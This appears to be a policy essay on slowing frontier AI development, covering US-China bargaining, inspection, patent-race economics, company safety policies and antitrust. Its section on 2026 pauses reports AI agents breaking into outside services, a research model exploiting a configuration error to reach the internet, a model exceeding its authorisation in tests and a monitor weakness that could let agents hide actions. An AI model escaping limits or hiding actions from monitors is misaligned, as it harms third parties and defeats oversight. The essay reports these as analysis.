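Offering to relax chip export controls would give China a reason to comply with an agreement, but it would also help China race if the agreement collapsed. Allies might enforce the controls less carefully if they expected Washington to give them up in a deal. As a compromise, the United States could supply additional chips only to data centres that inspectors can enter, and stop deliveries if China expelled the inspectors. China would keep the chips already delivered, so the first deliveries would need to be small.

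A crisis could change both governments' minds faster than any shift in the lead. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a scenario in which a president calls an emergency meeting about self-improving AI and, within a few phases, moves to a deal with China. The government would not have years to build a technical bureaucracy, so it would have to use whatever inspection methods already existed. That is a good reason to prepare those methods now, even for people who doubt that a deal is close.

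### Technology in exchange for restraint

The follower might want technology more than relief from threats. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, partly in exchange for nuclear states' help with civilian nuclear technology. In their 2022 draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar bargain, in which the follower would stay out of the most dangerous research and the leader would share other discoveries it had already tested.

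Money would be simpler to hand over, but paying the follower to stay out of the race may not work. Suppose winning is worth 10 to the follower and racing costs it 2. With a 30% chance of winning, its expected gain from racing is 1. The leader could offer to pay it every year to stay out. But the leader would get further ahead in the meantime, and the follower's chance of winning might fall to 15%. Its expected gain from racing would then be −0.5, so it would stay out even if the leader stopped paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment at the beginning fails because the follower could take the money and race anyway.

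If the leader shares enough technology to keep the follower's chance of winning at 30%, racing remains worth 1 to it, and the leader has to keep its promise. The follower's ability to resume the race enforces the bargain, but it also makes sharing risky. If the shared technology raised the follower's chance to 40%, racing would be worth 2, and the leader would have to offer twice as much to keep the follower from racing.

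Stafford and Trager find that the size of gap that allows a deal depends on the payoffs from AI. When early, basic advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a follower not to compete if the follower is far enough behind. When those advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the follower has to be close enough to force the leader into a deal. In some cases a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. These results support neither rushing to extend the American lead nor waiting for parity. To apply them, governments would need to know roughly how large the gap is, and current estimates disagree too much to establish that.

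The NPT's record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have. Stafford and Trager think help with civilian nuclear technology was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to do without them. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also held other countries back, and that some scholars believe civilian help has spread weapons technology. The treaty also had the two strongest rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, working together to limit everyone else. A closer equivalent in AI would be a joint American and Chinese offer to other countries, which would not slow the race between the two.

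Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A power reactor needs uranium enriched far less than a bomb does, so inspectors can measure the difference. A model that writes good software for hospitals can probably also help write software for AI research. The safest things to share would be test methods, security fixes and finished medical discoveries, but a follower may value those less than chips or training methods.

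### What inspectors would have to see

Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because governments can count large data centres and use sales records to trace many of the chips. A limit on training runs would also need to catch smaller, hidden sites. California's AI safety law treats a model as "frontier" when its training takes more than 10^26 operations. If each H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 750 of them would take over ten years to reach that threshold. With 10,000 chips, the run would take nine and a half months and draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

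That limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third within a year, the hidden site could train an equally good model in about three months.

Inspectors would need access to the operator's records or trustworthy devices on the chips to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. IFP therefore wants the government to speed up work on verification technology that countries could use without trusting each other.

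Self-improvement is even harder to detect, because it looks like ordinary research. Inspectors would need to know how much of the work AI systems did and whether people still directed it. Embedded evaluators could find this out, but thezvi reports that companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. An American company would worry far more about an evaluator who answered to Beijing, and Chinese companies would presumably feel the same about American evaluators. Even an honest company may not notice a breach in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion in Hong Kong, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

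Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. Stafford and Trager show that bargains over technology can survive when neither side can fully observe the other. They also note that a leader can hide a discovery only as long as it doesn't sell products based on it. The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspection must be. If it would gain 3 by secretly racing ahead and lose 6 if caught, a chance of detection above one in three would deter it. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth 54, the chance would have to exceed 90%. Inspection that is adequate for today's AI might therefore fail to deter cheating once superintelligence seems close.

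### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think Washington can learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks. This gives the leading state a good reason to attend, but it also gives the other side a reason to say little.

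The first round of US-China talks on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a state news agency report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, had urged the two sides to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but neither government announced any such discussion.

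At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. Without it, if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the victim would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

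By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington issued its rule on rented computing power.

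Xi and Trump met anyway, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

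UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether that round took place. In early December the Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong suggested that the two sides start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

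Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the Group of 20 summit. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, a quarrel over chips or rare earths could easily interrupt the talks on safety. Handling both also lets them exchange a concession in one area for one in the other, which would be harder for separate negotiators.

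## Leading AI companies that expect to be caught

The lead in AI models has recently passed from one American company to another about every two months, so a leading company has more reason than a leading state to expect to be caught. Like a state, it can try to hold its rivals back or accept limits that also bind them. Economists began to model the first option in the early 1980s, mostly as a contest between a monopolist and a newcomer over a patent.

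### What a leader will pay to stay ahead

Suppose a company earns 100 as a monopolist. If a rival enters the market, prices fall and each company earns 40. The incumbent would pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out, but the entrant would pay only 40 to get in. If entry depends on a patent that goes to whichever company spends more, the incumbent will outspend the entrant. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It holds whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors would earn together, even if the monopolist never uses the patent.

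*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reached the opposite result for research with an uncertain outcome. The incumbent keeps earning money from its old product until someone makes the discovery. Making the discovery itself would therefore partly replace income it already has, while the entrant has no such income to lose.

For example, suppose an incumbent's old product is worth 100. A new product would be worth 120 to whoever invents it first, and would make the old one worthless. A 10% chance of inventing it is worth 12 to an entrant. If the incumbent thinks the entrant has a 20% chance of inventing it should the incumbent fail, the same 10% chance is worth only 4 to the incumbent, which will therefore invest less. That value rises to 8 if the entrant has a 60% chance, and to 12 if the entrant is certain to succeed, because the incumbent then gains nothing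 by protecting its old product.

AI research is uncertain, as in Reinganum's model, but the leading companies expect to be overtaken so soon that they replace their own models every few months anyway. A later paper by Reinganum comes closer to this pattern, with a series of innovations in which each successful company holds a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger displaces it. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) add that a follower will keep competing only if it has some way to leap past the leader. AI developers have repeatedly leapt past each other, which helps to explain why none of the main ones has given up.

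Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits the contest for inputs better. A company that signs a contract for a new data centre will almost certainly get the computing power, and a rival won't. The leader may therefore pay more for chips, electricity or researchers than they are worth to anyone else. But it could also let a rival win and then buy what the rival has won. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) shows that if companies can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the entrant could then sell the patent to the incumbent for anything between 40 and 60. The purchase would preserve the monopoly, but competition authorities might block it.

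Both models fit frontier AI poorly in two respects. Winning a patent shuts others out, whereas an AI developer's rivals usually reach the same level some months later. Frontier AI also has no incumbent monopolist. Suppose two companies earn 40 each, and a third would reduce everyone's profit to 20. The newcomer would pay up to 20 to enter, and each incumbent would lose 20, so neither has reason to outbid it alone. Together they would lose 40, so they could afford to outbid it, but each would prefer the other to pay. A regulation that kept the newcomer out would solve this problem by making both incumbents bear the cost.

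### Contracts, customers and rules

Leading companies can entrench themselves without patents, for example by signing long contracts for computing power. These contracts secure their supply and leave less for smaller developers while chips are scarce. But a company that signs them because it fears being caught is taking a large risk, since it may not be able to afford the payments if it loses customers.

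Customers supply data as well as money. Their questions and complaints show a developer where its AI fails, which is one source of the feedback between use and technology in Sytsma's model. This advantage is smaller if rivals can distill the improved AI and recover part of what the developer learned.

Lock-in works when a customer has built its software, security checks and staff training around one supplier. It is weak for a programmer who can change models by editing one line of code, and probably stronger for a bank or hospital that has to approve every supplier.

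George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that established companies use it to restrict entry. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company can gain from supporting a costly rule even though it has to pay too. In the first example, a safety law costs every developer the same amount, whatever its size.

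| Cost of the law to each developer | Does the entrant come in? | Incumbent's profit after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 40 |
| 30 | Yes | 10 |
| 50 | No | 50 |
| 70 | No | 30 |

An incumbent that expects a rival to enter gains from any law that costs between 40 and 60 to comply with, because that is enough to keep the rival out but less than the incumbent would lose to competition.

Critics have made this charge against the companies that support pacing. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, spoke of a duopoly and a cartel, according to Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026).

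Whether the charge is fair depends on which companies the rules burden most. Audits with a fixed cost weigh most on small developers. Anthropic's safety policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work, which counts somewhat against the charge. A cap on model capability would restrict the leader and let others catch up, so a leader that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to propose one. A limit on how fast models may improve is more ambiguous, because it would slow the leader but also preserve its lead. Amodei's proposed law combines audits with limits on the speed of improvement, so he could be sincere about safety and the law could still protect the leading companies.

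### What companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes perhaps the most generous promise of any leading developer. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise would apply at the point when OpenAI was losing. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and had good enough values, and the Charter leaves the terms to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI was also a non-profit with little to sell when it made the promise. To keep it today, OpenAI would have to tell its investors that it was going to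 help a competitor win.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had published new principles in April. The new principles omit the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI reserves the right to update its positions as it learns more. It has never publicly said that a rival met the Charter's conditions.

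OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, deals with a careless rival. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattack, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI may lower these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must also

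- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- admit publicly that it is making the change
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show this

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when it appeared. The provision does offer some protection against a race to the bottom, because if every leading developer had the same rule, each would have to wait for another to lower its safeguards first. But a single developer without such a rule could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI would then have to stay only slightly safer than the least careful company with comparable models.

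OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it said that its Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

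Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic says the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes a short list of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

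| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
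| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference, because the policy does not list that situation. That situation is probably the most likely, and several models of the AI race predict the greatest danger there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had strongly considered a pause.

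The policy also sets a high threshold for "highly capable". Under the July version, the models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to be advancing at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. A company with such a model might gain or lose a lead very quickly. If Anthropic were eight weeks ahead, its commitment to delay would lapse after at most eight weeks, and possibly sooner, because eight weeks is hardly a significant lead.

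The change has a reasonable defence. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he pushed for it and that earlier versions had warned Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt expensive precautions or stop work.

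A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post objects that the change is massive, because Anthropic could have made the original promise conditional and did not. This seems correct. Rivals can rely on an unconditional promise without knowing what anyone else is doing. To apply the new commitments, Anthropic must know how far behind its competitors are and how careful they have been, and competitors mostly keep that secret. Anthropic's board can also revise the policy, and the company had published nine versions by July 2026. Still, a promise that a company will abandon under pressure reassures nobody for long, and a conditional promise may at least give rivals a reason to show that they are careful.

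### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, although neither had promised to do so in these circumstances.

The first pause followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) were still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August.

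In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and blocked internet access.

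Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities.

It is hard to tell whether any company lost its lead by taking these steps. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much later its next models would arrive. The first pause lasted two weeks for some of the training, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The second pause lasted 11 days. The lead changes hands about every two months, so a delay of several weeks could lose a company first place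 for a while, but would be unlikely to leave it too far behind to compete. Anthropic's pause probably reduced OpenAI's disadvantage, since both were slower at around the same time. Shelving a finished model is more expensive, because the company has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it.

No leading developer is known to have stopped work because OpenAI did. Anthropic paused at a similar time, but the timing does not show that one pause caused the other. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company whose product breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers.

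OpenAI paused twice in a close race, without any assurance that others would follow. Those pauses weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. But they lasted weeks and were for repairing faults that OpenAI's engineers could find. Neither pause shows that a company would stop for a year because nobody understood its model well enough.

Outsiders also had trouble judging whether it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the testing groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

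### Why an agreement to slow down needs legal cover

Each company would give up much less in a joint pause than by stopping alone. Suppose there are three companies, each three weeks behind the next. If the leader alone stops for eight weeks, it falls to third place, but if all three stop for that long, their order stays the same.

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a promise to slow development as a restriction on output or innovation. A good motive may not help, because the case for pacing closely resembles a defence the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. An engineers' association had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the court would not accept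 a defence that competition itself was harmful.

Companies that agree to slow AI development risk being sued. *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of making such a pact, according to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*. Six days earlier, Amodei had asked in his first essay for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

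Most of the officials quoted by Mondaq think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine work on safety is already legal. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. In 2014 the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and the same reasoning could apply to warnings about dangerous behaviour by AI models.

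The officials are probably right about sharing test results or security fixes. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance from the department also would not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of joint research, gives only partial protection. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking experts in November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

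Legislators have reason to be careful about granting an exemption. Loupia cites the European Union's 2021 emissions case, in which BMW and Volkswagen were fined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve a product can easily agree to leave it worse than it could be. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

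An exemption could reduce this danger if it expired after a fixed period, covered only named safety measures and required a government official to attend the talks. A developer that chose not to take part could still gain on the others while they waited. A legal limit would bind that developer too, and companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement with each other. American law already lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, even one that would reduce competition.
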